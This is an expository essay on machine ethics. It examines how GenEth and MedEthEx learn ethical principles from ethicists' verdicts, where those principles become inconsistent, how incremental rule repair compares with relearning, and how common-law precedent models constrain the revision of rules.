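Contradictions matter more once a machine uses the principle to choose among several actions. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that reminds people to take medication. An overseer enters when the medication is due, how much harm a missed dose could do, how much the medication helps, and how many hours would pass before the harm occurred or the benefit was lost. The robot adjusts the duty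 scores of its possible actions as time passes, sorts the actions with the principle, and performs one from the top group.

Sorting actions by preference requires a coherent ordering. In their paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation (if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C), which divides actions into ranked groups whose members are equally preferable. The learning procedure does not guarantee transitivity. A sorting routine that checks whether swerving is preferable to staying in lane gets a yes, and it also gets a yes for the reverse, so the result may depend on which action came first in the list.

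*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) sensibly treats neither action as ethically preferable when one clause favours the first and another favours the second. Swerving and staying in lane would then be tied. The tie would result from two broad guesses favouring different actions, not from any ethicist's view that the actions are equally good.

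Treating contradictions as ties doesn't produce ranked groups either. Suppose three actions differ only on autonomy, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. The final driving principle covers autonomy differentials of −1, so it ranks each neighbouring pair in both orders, which makes both pairs ties. But it does not cover a differential of −2, so the action with a score of 1 is strictly preferable to the one with −1. The middle action therefore ties with two actions that can't be in the same group. If the program put all three in one group, it would treat a difference of 2 on autonomy as irrelevant, which contradicts the verdict in case 1.

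The same problem appears in a worked example by Liao and colleagues. Their eldercare robot has seven duties and a principle with ten clauses. In one situation its battery is low, and charging is 3 points better than looking for new tasks on staying ready for use, but 2 points worse on doing good to the patient. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is at least 3 better on readiness and no more than 2 worse on doing good, so charging is preferable to looking for tasks. Under another, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better on doing good and no more than 3 worse on readiness, so looking for tasks is also preferable to charging. Liao and colleagues list only the second preference. The omission does no harm in this situation, because the robot ranks warning the patient about refused medication above both actions.

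### What would repair the ordering

A principle's preferences would be coherent if it met two extra requirements. First, it must never cover both a set of differentials and its reversal. Second, if it covers two sets of differentials, it must also cover their sum, because the differentials between A and C are those between A and B plus those between B and C.

The cautious principle always meets the first requirement. The second is much more demanding, and for the four verdicts that trained MedEthEx, no fitting principle can meet both. Consider a patient with three options on the table:

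| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Try again | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A compromise | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Accepting beats trying again with duty differences of (−4, −4, 3), exactly those in the verdict on the religious refusal. Trying again beats the compromise with differences of (2, 2, −2), the same as in the verdict on the cancer patient. The compromise beats accepting with differences of (2, 2, −1), which are at least as high on every duty as those in the verdict on the cancer patient. Every principle that fits the verdicts therefore ranks the three actions in a cycle, and a robot sorting them would find no best action.

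This is closely connected to the failure of fixed weights. A weighted sum always gives a transitive ordering because it ranks actions by their totals. Conversely, if scores can be arbitrarily high or low, a principle can meet both requirements only when some set of nonnegative weights fits the same verdicts. Suppose no such weights exist. A standard result about linear inequalities then implies that some of the positive cases, perhaps repeated, add up to zero or less on every duty. Under the second requirement, the principle must cover that sum. But the reversed sum is at least as high on every duty, so the principle covers that too, which violates the first requirement.

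Anderson and Anderson wanted principles that could put actions in order and also express judgments that no set of weights can. These two aims conflict when the program uses only the differences between actions' scores. A program that used the scores themselves could avoid ranking actions in a circle by giving special importance to a fully autonomous decision.

The six driving verdicts do not require this flexibility. Weights of 3 for collision, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm fit all of them, with totals for the preferable action of 2, 2, 4, 9, 2 and 2. These weights give a transitive ordering and favor swerving around the crate, although other weights that fit would favor hitting it. The same preferences can be written as a list of clauses, so GenEth's language could express a coherent principle. The program did not find it because coherence was not one of its requirements.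 The list would be longer and harder to read, which is a drawback if people are supposed to inspect it.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson compared the system's choices with those of five ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers. The 28 multiple-choice questions came from four domains in which GenEth had learned a principle: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and at least three of the five agreed with it on every question. The most contested domain was treatment, where the question was again whether to accept a patient's refusal.

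These numbers are less impressive than they look. One of the five respondents was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (about 85%). Seventeen of the 28 questions (about 60%) were also training cases. GenEth's principles must reproduce the training verdicts, so on those questions the test measures only whether other ethicists share the verdicts. This matters because the method depends on consensus, but it isn't evidence that the principle generalises well.

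The remaining 11 questions test generalisation, and the four outside ethicists gave 44 answers to them. The overall total allows for anywhere from 27 (61%) to 44 (100%) agreements among those answers, depending on how many of the 17 disagreements were on these questions. The low end is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

Only two of the new questions concerned driving. In one, the driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit. If mild speeding scores one step on the speed duty, as it does in the hospital case, the final principle favors taking control from the driver. No verdict requires this answer, and most of the ethicists apparently agreed with it, so at least one of GenEth's guesses may have been good. In the other, the driver brakes for a bale of hay, and no vehicle is mentioned behind the car.

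A multiple-choice test also can't reveal contradictions, because it records only one choice per question. A principle that equally supports the opposite choice would still get full marks. Finding these contradictions requires querying the principle about each pair of actions in both orders and testing sets of three or more actions. A computer could run both checks on every possible case in the driving example, without an ethicist.

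Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the score by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more directly. This would help the test isolate the principle, but it would also make the test easier. People who disagree with the system may be noticing something that its list of duties leaves out, and this is harder to detect if the questions direct their attention to the listed duties.

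Later work mostly changed what the principle was used for. The 2015 paper by Anderson and Anderson reprints the driving principle and the same test results. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth began as a standalone tool for recording medical ethicists' decisions about handwritten scenarios, while in the eldercare setting a robot continually evaluates its options using GenEth's principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes virtual and physical versions of such a robot. Liao and colleagues describe the same learning procedure as the 2014 paper, and add a way to explain the robot's choices by showing which clause and which duty scores defeated each rejected action. They leave for future work the link between a principle and the cases that produced it, which a user would need to tell an answer forced by those cases from a guess.

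## Repairing the current principle instead of relearning it

GenEth discards its principle after every new verdict, so its answer about the crate could change even when no verdict required the change. A program can instead keep the current principle and change only the clauses that the new case shows to be wrong.

### The repair cycle

INTHELEX, a program that learns logical rules from examples arriving one at a time, works this way. *Multistrategy Theory Revision* (Esposito, Semeraro and colleagues, 2000) describes how the program first tests its current rules on each new example and leaves them unchanged if they classify it correctly.

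If the rules miss a positive example, INTHELEX picks a clause and widens it just enough to cover the example. It then checks the wider clause against every stored negative example, and tries another clause if it finds a conflict. If it can't safely widen any clause, it adds a new one copied from the example. If the rules cover a negative example, INTHELEX finds a clause responsible and adds a condition that excludes the example without losing any stored positive one. If none of these changes work, it records the example as an exception, which it checks before the rules.

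When a clause is a list of lower bounds, widening it means lowering some of the bounds, and narrowing it means raising some. Suppose a program applies this cycle to the principle GenEth learned from the first two driving verdicts, "lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1; or lane ≥ 1". The principle first needs repair at case 4, the bale of hay, where the first clause covers the negative case and no clause covers the positive one.

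Raising the first clause's harm bound to −3 excludes the negative case. (Raising its collision bound to 0 would also work.) To cover the positive case, the program could lower that clause's autonomy bound to −2 or the other clause's lane bound to 0. But either change would also cover the reversal of case 1, and the system would take control from a driver who is just steering around an object. So the program adds a clause copied from case 4. The remaining repairs go the same way:

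| Case | Change to the first clause | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Add harm ≥ −3 | New clause: collision ≥ 1, lane ≥ 0, speed ≥ 0, harm ≥ 4 |
| 5 | Add speed ≥ −3 | New clause: collision ≥ 0, lane ≥ 0, speed ≥ 4, harm ≥ 0 |
| 6 | Raise the harm bound to −1 | Widen the clause from case 4 to collision ≥ 0, lane ≥ 0, speed ≥ 0, harm ≥ 2 |

The repaired principle fits all six verdicts. It has four clauses, one fewer than GenEth's principle, but 13 bounds that exclude something, compared with GenEth's nine. It contradicts itself in 432 of the 3,645 possible driving cases (about 12%), compared with 71% for GenEth's, and gives no answer in another 212. Most of this improvement comes from copying new clauses cautiously from cases, which a relearning program could also do.

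### Which stored cases need checking

A narrowed clause covers only cases that it covered before, so the program needs to check only that the principle still covers every earlier positive case. When a clause is widened or added, the principle still covers everything it used to, so the program needs to check only that it doesn't now cover an earlier negative case. Since every verdict supplies one positive and one negative case, the program needs to check each change against half of the case base.

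How much work this saves depends on the old principle's result for the new case. If it gave no answer, the program only has to widen it. If it ranked each action above the other, the program only has to narrow it. If it gave the wrong answer, as with the bale of hay, the program has to do both and still goes through the whole case base.

A program can save more work by recording which cases each clause covers. *A Fast Partial Memory Approach to Incremental Learning*, by Biba, Ferilli and colleagues, describes a version of INTHELEX that keeps this record, so it needs to check a changed clause only against the examples linked to it.

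The shortcut fails if rules can contain "unless". *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2014) gives an example about recognising fights in surveillance video. One clause determines when a fight starts, and another ends it when one of the two people walks. If the second clause is narrowed so that the fight ends only when someone walks away from the other person, the rules will recognise fighting at more moments than before. Similarly, narrowing an exception to an ethical principle would widen the principle.

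### What the program has to remember

INTHELEX keeps every example and checks each proposed change against all of them, which guarantees that the revised rules fit every known example. However, the checks take longer as the number of stored examples grows.

With lower-bound clauses, some cases are redundant. The bale of hay (case 4) is at least as high on every duty as case 6, where a person is in front of the car, so any principle that covers case 6 also covers case 4. After case 6, the program could delete case 4 without weakening the coverage constraint. But if it did, and the ethicists later withdrew their verdict on case 6, the principle would no longer have to cover case 4. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a known change to a definition affects some past labels and the program must work out which.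 A program that had deleted its old cases could not do this.

Katzouris and colleagues' program, ILED, keeps all its examples in a database but rarely has to reread them. Each clause has a summary, called a support set, that describes in detail the kinds of positive example the clause covers. When ILED narrows a clause, it makes sure the replacement still covers everything in the support set.

The medical verdicts show why this helps. Before seeing the virus case, a program might cover both the cancer and facial growth patients with one clause whose bounds are (0, 2, −2). Once the virus case has a verdict, the two patients can't share a clause, because raising any single bound to exclude the new negative case would also exclude at least one of them. A support set containing both patients would show that the clause has to split in two, with one part requiring at least 1 on nonmaleficence and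 the other at least 3 on beneficence.

ILED goes back to the database only when it adds a new clause. It then checks the clause against each stored batch of examples once and narrows it wherever they conflict. One pass is enough because narrowing the clause preserves its correct results on the batches already checked.

Biba and colleagues tested the cheaper policy of keeping only some of the examples. INTHELEX had to recognise which of three series a scientific paper came from, among other tasks. These are the results for one of the series, a journal:

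| Examples kept | Accuracy on new papers | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.6% | 27.6 s |
| The most recent quarter | 88.8% | 6.1 s |
| Only those that had changed the rules | 84.4% | 3.0 s |
| Those that had changed the rules, plus some extra negative ones | 87.4% | 6.9 s |

Keeping only the examples that had changed the rules worked badly because, in some runs, no negative example had ever changed them. Nothing then stopped the program from widening its rules too far. This failure couldn't happen with ethical verdicts, since each one comes with a negative case. But none of the partial policies in the table guarantees the coverage constraint. The experiments measured accuracy on new papers, and rules can do well on those while misclassifying an old example the program has discarded.

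At the other extreme, the program keeps only the principle. Di Mauro, Esposito and colleagues define an incremental learner strictly, as one that takes in one example at a time, never reprocesses earlier ones and retains a single knowledge structure. Such a program would break old verdicts if it revised the principle carelessly. For example, it might raise the first clause's lane bound to 1 to exclude the negative bale-of-hay case. The principle would then no longer cover cases 1 and 3, and the program would have no record of either.

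With lower-bound clauses, a program can keep the principle consistent with every earlier verdict without storing any cases. When a clause covers a new negative case, the program replaces the clause with one copy for each duty, and in each copy it raises that duty's bound to just above the negative case's value. Together the copies cover everything the old clause covered except cases that are no higher than the negative case on any duty, which no principle that fits the verdicts can cover. The program then adds a clause whose lower bounds are the new positive case's values. This clause covers only cases that every fitting principle must cover. The revised principle therefore keeps all the old verdicts, as long as some principle fits both the old and new ones.

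Repairing the principle has two serious drawbacks. First, the principle grows quickly. Excluding the negative case from the bale of hay would turn one clause into four. Autonomy gets no copy of the clause because the negative case already has the highest possible value on that duty. Second, without stored cases, the program can't detect when no list of clauses fits all the verdicts. It would follow the new verdict and drop the old one without warning, whereas a program with stored cases could detect the conflict and consult the ethicist.

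### Two meanings of minimal change

People who favour repair often say that a revision should change as little as possible. This could mean making the fewest edits to the principle's text or changing its answers in the fewest cases, and these goals can conflict.

MedEthEx's principle recommends trying again whenever a patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous and risks any harm. Suppose ethicists now judge that the professional should accept such a refusal if it risks only some harm and the patient loses no benefit. The faulty clause requires at least 1 on nonmaleficence and at least −2 on autonomy, so it covers the new negative case, (2, 0, −2). However the program repairs this clause, it must also add a clause that recommends accepting the refusal.

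The repair with the fewest edits adds a requirement of at least 1 on beneficence. This excludes the new negative case and still covers the cancer patient. But it removes the recommendation to try again when the patient risks severe harm and loses no benefit, (4, 0, −2), which leaves the principle with no answer for that patient. To keep that recommendation, the program must add another clause that requires at least 3 on nonmaleficence and −2 on autonomy. The principle is then longer, but its answer changes in only one of the 18 possible cases, compared with two under the shorter repair.

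I prefer the longer repair here, since a verdict about moderate harm is a poor reason to stop challenging a refusal that risks severe harm. The careful program without stored cases always changes the fewest answers, because it changes only those that the new verdict requires.

Wrobel's *On the proper definition of minimality in specialization and theory revision* examines a similar conflict for logical theories. Suppose a theory contains "Ann is a nurse" and "every nurse has a pass", which together imply that Ann has a pass. It then turns out that Ann is not a nurse. A revision that loses as few consequences as possible can delete the first statement but keep "Ann has a pass", even though the theory no longer gives any reason to believe it. Worse, adding the negation of the deleted statement after such a revision can produce a theory that implies an answer to every question its language can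 express.

Wrobel therefore requires each statement in the revised theory to be an old statement or a narrower version of one. If the old theory wrongly implied that Ann has a pass, its rule could be narrowed to cover every nurse except Ann. But lists of exceptions can become very long. Wrobel's program lets the user decide when a list is too long, then looks for a general condition to replace it. The paper doesn't settle when a shorter theory is worth a larger change.

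### The difficulty of finding the smallest repair

For norms with triggers and deadlines, finding the smallest repair is NP-complete, just like finding a norm that fits. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*. They were interested in norms that people already accept but that fail to achieve their objective. Their proof uses the fact that a fixed vocabulary limits how far apart two norms can be. If revisions up to that limit are allowed, deciding whether a suitable revision exists is the same as deciding whether any norm fits the data, which is already NP-hard. The result holds for any distance that a computer can calculate quickly, such as the number of alternatives added and removed.

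This proof doesn't apply to lists of lower bounds, where finding some fitting principle is easy. But finding the smallest repair is still hard there, even if the old principle has one clause and only the newest verdict contradicts it.

Suppose the clause covers many positive cases and the new negative one. Each replacement clause must exclude the negative case by requiring a higher value on some duty, so it can keep only the positive cases that exceed the negative one on that duty. Using the fewest clauses therefore means choosing the fewest duties such that each positive case exceeds the negative one on at least one of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

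Any set cover problem can take this form. Each set becomes a duty, and there is one extra duty. Each item becomes a positive case with 1 on the duties for the sets that contain it, −1 on the extra duty and 0 on the rest. The new verdict has 1 on the extra duty and 0 on the others. The smallest repaired principle then has one clause for each set in the smallest cover, plus one for the new verdict.

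In practice, ethical principles have few duties. With the five driving duties, there are only 31 combinations to try for each faulty clause.

### Measured comparisons with relearning

Esposito and colleagues compared INTHELEX with INDUBI/H, a program that learns from all its examples at once. The task was to identify which of three publications a paper came from, using the layout of its front page. There were 92 papers, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 33 random splits into learning and test sets. These are the average accuracies on the test papers:

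| Publication | INDUBI/H on all learning examples | INTHELEX from scratch | INDUBI/H on 30%, then repair by INTHELEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIS | 89.6% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| PAMI | 88.9% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| ICML | 96.2% | 83.0% | 90.1% |

Starting from scratch, INTHELEX did significantly worse than INDUBI/H on two of the three publications. When it repaired rules that INDUBI/H had already learned, it did significantly worse only on ICML. Esposito and colleagues suspect that receiving all the positive examples first hurt INTHELEX. They say that it ran much faster but give no figures. Its clauses were longer, and some of its rules were exceptions. Because the two programs also differ in other ways, the gap in accuracy is not due only to repair.

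Katzouris and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they built ILED from XHAIL, which learns from the whole batch. In the table, precision is the percentage of reported events that were real, and recall is the percentage of real events that the rules reported.

| Data | Program | Time | Size of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | ILED, 50 examples at a time | 23 s | 17.5 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
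| | ILED, 100 at a time | 287 s | 17.5 | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| | XHAIL | 1,561 s | 15.0 | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Synthetic video | ILED, 50 at a time | 34 s | 138.5 | 57.6% | 71.8% |
| | ILED, 100 at a time | 468 s | 126.4 | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| | XHAIL | 21,429 s | 118.2 | 63.8% | 71.9% |
| City transport | ILED, 10 at a time | 1.9 h | 24.1 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| | XHAIL | 4.4 h | 24.0 | 66.2% | 62.6% |

ILED was between 2 and 630 times faster than XHAIL, and its rules were up to 17% larger. The comparison understates the time saved by repairing rules, because XHAIL learned only once, and a program that relearned after every batch would have to repeat much of that work.

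ILED gets this speed partly by never deleting a clause or a condition, and it chooses new clauses based only on the latest batch. A poor early choice can therefore lead to many later repairs. ILED also assumes that every label is correct, which is worrying for ethics, where an early verdict may well be wrong. For the real video data, the researchers had to pick out an error-free portion by hand.

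Newer software weakens the argument from speed. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) describes a rule learner that stores its analysis of earlier examples and reuses it when new ones arrive. It learns the same optimal set of rules as it would from all the examples at once. The tutorial also warns that if a new file doesn't declare which rules are allowed, the program ignores the new examples and returns its old answer without an error message. Anyone using the program for ethical verdicts should check the coverage constraint separately.

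### Continuity or a better principle

Relearning from six driving verdicts is practically instant, so the case for repair in machine ethics has to rest on continuity. Users learn when they can trust a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, pointed out that an update can make a system more accurate overall and still make the team perform worse, because it changes answers the user had come to rely on. They found that standard retraining did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains, and proposed penalising new errors during training. However, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, note that the more closely a model has to match its earlier version, the more accuracy it loses.

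Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses in models judging whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, the regression rate from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 was 6.7%. The coverage constraint eliminates negative flips on judged cases, but users also rely on answers in cases that no ethicist has judged.

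An update can also change the reason for an answer without changing the answer. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) found that relearning a decision tree on new data with CART, a standard method, substantially changed the explanations for many examples. With a modified version that penalises such changes, most changes were minor.

In the hospital case, GenEth's principle gives the same answer after six verdicts as after four, but for a different reason. After four, it leaves the driver in control under a clause that requires an autonomy differential of at least −1. After six, it does so under the clause about preventing harm, whereas the repaired principle keeps the original reason.

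But GenEth's new reason is better, since the driver is speeding to get someone to hospital. Without the passenger, the repaired principle would still recommend leaving the driver in control, because the repair raised the speed bound only as far as case 5 required, while GenEth's would recommend taking control. This is the mild speeding question from the Ethical Turing Test, on which most of the ethicists apparently agreed with GenEth. After all six verdicts, the repaired principle also still recommends taking control and hitting the crate, although this was only ever a guess.

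Some recent systems repair their rules without guaranteeing that old answers survive. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), a language model edits a classification rule written as computer code. The model is told to make small adjustments, and it is given the reasons for earlier changes and a list of any cases that the last change broke. It is also told to try not to break more cases, but the new rule does not have to meet that condition. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) uses local repair for an agent that learns how its environment works. When a prediction fails, the agent widens its rules or prunes a clause instead of learning again from the whole history. Local repair suits an agent that has to keep acting while it learns, but an ethical adviser can usually take longer to update its principle.

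Keeping answers consistent matters most when someone has endorsed them or come to depend on them, and much less when they are guesses that nobody has examined. A program could therefore relearn its principle, compare the new answers with the old ones, and ask an ethicist about any changes that the verdicts don't require. In the driving example, it would have asked about the crate after the second verdict, when GenEth's answer first changed.

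## Narrowing a rule while keeping past outcomes in the common law

Courts had to revise rules without disturbing old verdicts long before programs did. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, much of the law comes from earlier court decisions, called precedents. A court that faces a binding precedent must either follow it or distinguish it, which means pointing to a relevant difference that justifies the opposite outcome in the new case. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) gives the most developed formal account of how courts can distinguish precedents while remaining bound by them.

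### Emma and Max

In Horty's example, Jack and Jo have two children and have agreed to treat each other's decisions about them as precedents. One night their daughter Emma asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television. Emma has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes because Emma is nine, and the household now has a rule that children aged nine or older can stay up.

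The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has also done his chores and left his dinner, but he hasn't done his homework, so Jack says no. Max objects that Jo's rule covers him. Jack can reply that Emma had done her homework, and narrow the rule so that children aged nine or older can stay up unless their homework is unfinished. The household also gains a new rule against staying up with unfinished homework.

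Jack is not free to rewrite Jo's rule however he likes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson, set out two conditions for such changes. A later court may only add restrictions to the earlier rule, so the new version never covers anything the old one didn't. The narrowed rule must also still support the outcome in the case that introduced it, and in any other case that relied on it. Horty tries three revisions, all of which would stop Max from staying up:

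| Who can stay up under the revised rule | Does it only narrow Jo's rule? | Does it still support Emma's outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged nine or older, unless their homework is unfinished | Yes | Yes |
| Girls | No, it also covers a seven-year-old girl | Yes |
| Children aged nine or older who have finished their dinner | Yes | No |

These conditions are stricter than the coverage constraint. A program repairing a principle can widen an old clause, as in the last of the driving repairs, but a court must leave the old rule's scope unchanged and add a new rule. Raz and Simpson also require the rule that originally justified an outcome to keep justifying it, whereas the coverage constraint allows any clause to justify it. GenEth's relearned driving principle would fail this requirement in the hospital case because its answer came to depend on a different clause.

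### Ranking reasons instead of rewriting rules

Horty prefers to describe the same practice without rules. In his reason model, a case consists of factors, each of which favours one side. Emma is at least nine and has done her chores, and both factors favour letting her stay up. Her unfinished dinner counts against it. A reason is any set of factors that favour the same side, and a decision ranks the winning side's stated reason above every reason the losing side had in that case.

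Jo's decision therefore ranks being nine or older above an unfinished dinner. Jack's decision ranks unfinished homework above being nine or older, above having done the chores, and above both together.

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, states the definition in symbols. Suppose a court decides a case with factors X in favour of side s, for the stated reason R. The decision ranks a set of factors U below a set V whenever U contains only factors from X that favour the losing side, and V contains only factors that favour s and includes all of R. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks some U below some V and also V below U. If the collection is consistent, a court may make any new decision that keeps it consistent.

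Jack's decision passes. He can refuse Max, but not because of Max's unfinished dinner. Giving that reason would have ranked an unfinished dinner above being nine or older, and Jo had already ranked them the other way.

Horty proves that this model and a precise version of the rule-narrowing model permit the same decisions. Suppose two cases were decided for opposite sides, one based on reason R and the other on reason Q. If Q was absent from the case decided on R, the court can add "unless Q" to that case's rule without changing its outcome. Likewise, if R was absent from the case decided on Q, the court can add "unless R" to the other rule. If both reasons were present in both cases, neither exception works, because each rule would stop supporting its own outcome. This is also the only situation in which the two rankings conflict, since one decision puts R above Q and the other puts Q above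 R. With more decisions, the court adds every exception it needs, and none of them applies to the rule's own case.

The consistency test only catches direct clashes, so it can pass a ranking that goes in a circle. Suppose the parents make four decisions, each about a child with just one factor on either side:

- Unfinished homework outweighs being nine or older.
- Having done the chores outweighs unfinished homework.
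- An unfinished dinner outweighs having done the chores.
- Being nine or older outweighs an unfinished dinner.

No two of these contradict each other, yet no set of weights could fit them all. A court that only ever chooses between two outcomes can tolerate this, but it is more of a problem for a robot that has to rank several actions, as with the medical verdicts that put three options in a cycle.

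### How far a precedent reaches

Horty now calls the result model described earlier the a fortiori model. On this model, a precedent binds only cases at least as strong for the side that won, whatever reasons the court gave. When cases are described by factors, the precedent binds a new case only if the new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the old case and no factor for the loser that the old case lacked.

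The household has two factors in favour of staying up and two against, which allows nine kinds of case with something to be said on both sides. After the decisions about Emma and Max, the answers are:

| In favour | Dinner unfinished | Homework unfinished | Both unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or older | Yes (reason model only) | No (reason model only) | No |
| Chores done | Free | No (reason model only) | No |
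| Both | Yes | No (reason model only) | No |

The reason model settles eight of the nine, and the a fortiori model settles four. Both models leave open the case of a child under nine who has done the chores but not finished dinner.

The extra reach comes entirely from what the parents said. If Jack had refused Max because his dinner and his homework were both unfinished, the reason model would settle only five cases. Mullins points out that a reason with more factors binds fewer later courts, because fewer cases contain all of them. Jack may never have thought about a child who ate dinner but skipped homework, yet he has decided that child's case by how he worded his reason. This is a drawback of letting stated reasons bind, especially if the person giving them is tired and in a hurry.

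If we replace factors with duties, the a fortiori model gives exactly the forced cases described earlier. The cautious principle is the same model written as a list of clauses.

The reason model could settle some of the cases for which MedEthEx could only produce a guess. One was (2, 0, −2), where treatment would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit. The ethicists had said the doctor should try again with the cancer patient, (2, 2, −2). If their reason was that treatment would prevent harm, they had ranked that reason above an equal lead on autonomy. Only that lead favours accepting the refusal in the new case, so the answer there would also be to try again. If their reason was the prevented harm and the added benefit together, the new case would remain undecided. Asking the ethicists for their reason might therefore have been enough to settle it.

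The reason model is hard to apply to scored duties. When Horty extended it to factors that come in degrees, it collapsed into the a fortiori model, because any drop in a score can serve as a new reason for the other side. Someone who wants to accept the refusal can point out that the treatment brings no benefit, which was not true of the cancer patient. A later decision-maker can then distinguish every case that is even one point weaker on one duty. Horty's *Modifying the reason model* (2020) suggests a change that keeps the two models apart. To prevent the collapse, someone has to specify which differences in score amount to a reason and which only weaken an existing one.

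### Do rules bind a court that can rewrite them?

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, the main defenders of a stricter view, think a court must apply any earlier rule that covers its case, unless it has the authority to overrule the earlier decision and chooses to. They think distinguishing a precedent just changes its rule. If Jack can add an exception whenever he dislikes the result, it is hard to see how Jo's rule ever bound him. Simpson himself called this a paradox.

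The two conditions on narrowing are a partial answer, since they rule out some changes. But a court only rewrites a rule if it thinks the new version is better, so why should it limit itself to improvements that meet these conditions?

Horty replies that the ranking of reasons, not the rules, has always bound the courts. The conditions on narrowing describe which changes to the rules leave that ranking intact. Jack's exception contradicts nothing that Jo decided, because Emma had no unfinished homework for Jo to weigh. Mullins adds that distinguishing only adds to the ranking, so the household is more constrained after Jack's decision than before. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, argues that strict rule theorists ignore the practice of distinguishing, and that their objections to theories based on analogy apply at least as well to their own theories.

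The reply rebuts the charge that Jack is unconstrained, but how much it constrains him depends on what kinds of narrowing the household allows. The two conditions permit more than they seem to. Suppose Jack narrows Jo's rule to children aged nine or older *who have done their chores*. This only adds a restriction, and it still supports Emma's outcome. Jack could then refuse a ten-year-old who has left both the chores and the dinner unfinished, although Jo's ranking requires him to say yes if undone chores are only the lack of a reason to say yes, rather than a reason to say no. The equivalence with the reason model therefore needs a further limit. Horty's precise version supplies it by requiring the narrowed rule to exclude every case in which the reason for the new decision is present.

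Horty regards Jack's move as overruling Jo without admitting it. Mullins calls it restrictive reinterpretation and points out that appellate courts do it. Under the former English doctrine of "common employment", an employer was not liable for injuries that one employee caused another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts can narrow every precedent in this way, down to the full list of factors that favoured its outcome, the reason model collapses into the a fortiori model, and the stated reasons have no binding force of their own.

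Distinguishing a case can be hard to tell apart from reinterpreting it. "Unless their homework is unfinished" and "if their homework is finished" describe the same children. Jack has distinguished Emma's case if unfinished homework is a reason against staying up, but he has reinterpreted it if finished homework was one of the reasons in her favour. One could try to remove the difference by treating every missing factor as a reason for the other side, but Mullins objects that this is often wrong. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, bribing a competitor's employee counts against a company, but the absence of a bribe doesn't count in its favour.

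Mullins suggests that repeated use can protect a stated reason from being narrowed. For example, two courts might each rule that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry an assistance animal. In the first case, the animal was on a leash. In the second it was not, but the passenger had bought it a ticket. Both courts gave the same reason, that it was an assistance animal. If a later court has to reinterpret related cases together, it can't say that the leash was essential to the first ruling, because there was no leash in the second. Mullins is inclined to treat the requirement to reinterpret cases together as a demand for coherence rather than a strict legal limit, so a court that ignored it would look unprincipled but would still be within its powers.

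### What justifies keeping the ranking

A court that thinks an earlier ranking was wrong still needs some reason to respect it. The reason Horty gives in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* is social coordination. Many people whose values partly differ have to make decisions for the same community. Under the reason model, they build a common ranking gradually, each settling an open part of it in response to an actual case, so nobody has to work out the whole ranking in advance. Horty thinks this is a rational way to combine people's values, but he doesn't claim it is the best one.

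Mullins gives a different justification for the freedom to distinguish. A court has authority only over the dispute in front of it, so it can't settle how to weigh factors that the dispute didn't involve. This also explains why a later court can distinguish a precedent on its own authority but would need a special power to reinterpret one.

These arguments work well for Jack and Jo. They agreed to respect each other's decisions, and the agreement would be worth little if it covered only the decisions they both thought were right. The arguments apply less well to the ethicists who train a program. If they collect verdicts to find out what is right, then each verdict is evidence, and there is no special reason to keep a mistaken one. Horty discusses a "natural model" of precedent, which treats past decisions as ordinary facts to consider along with everything else. That seems closer to how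 an ethicist should treat a colleague's opinion. The case for binding precedent is stronger when a program serves an institution. In a hospital, for example, staff may disagree about refusals, but a patient's treatment should not depend on who is on duty.

### A robot that learns from household decisions

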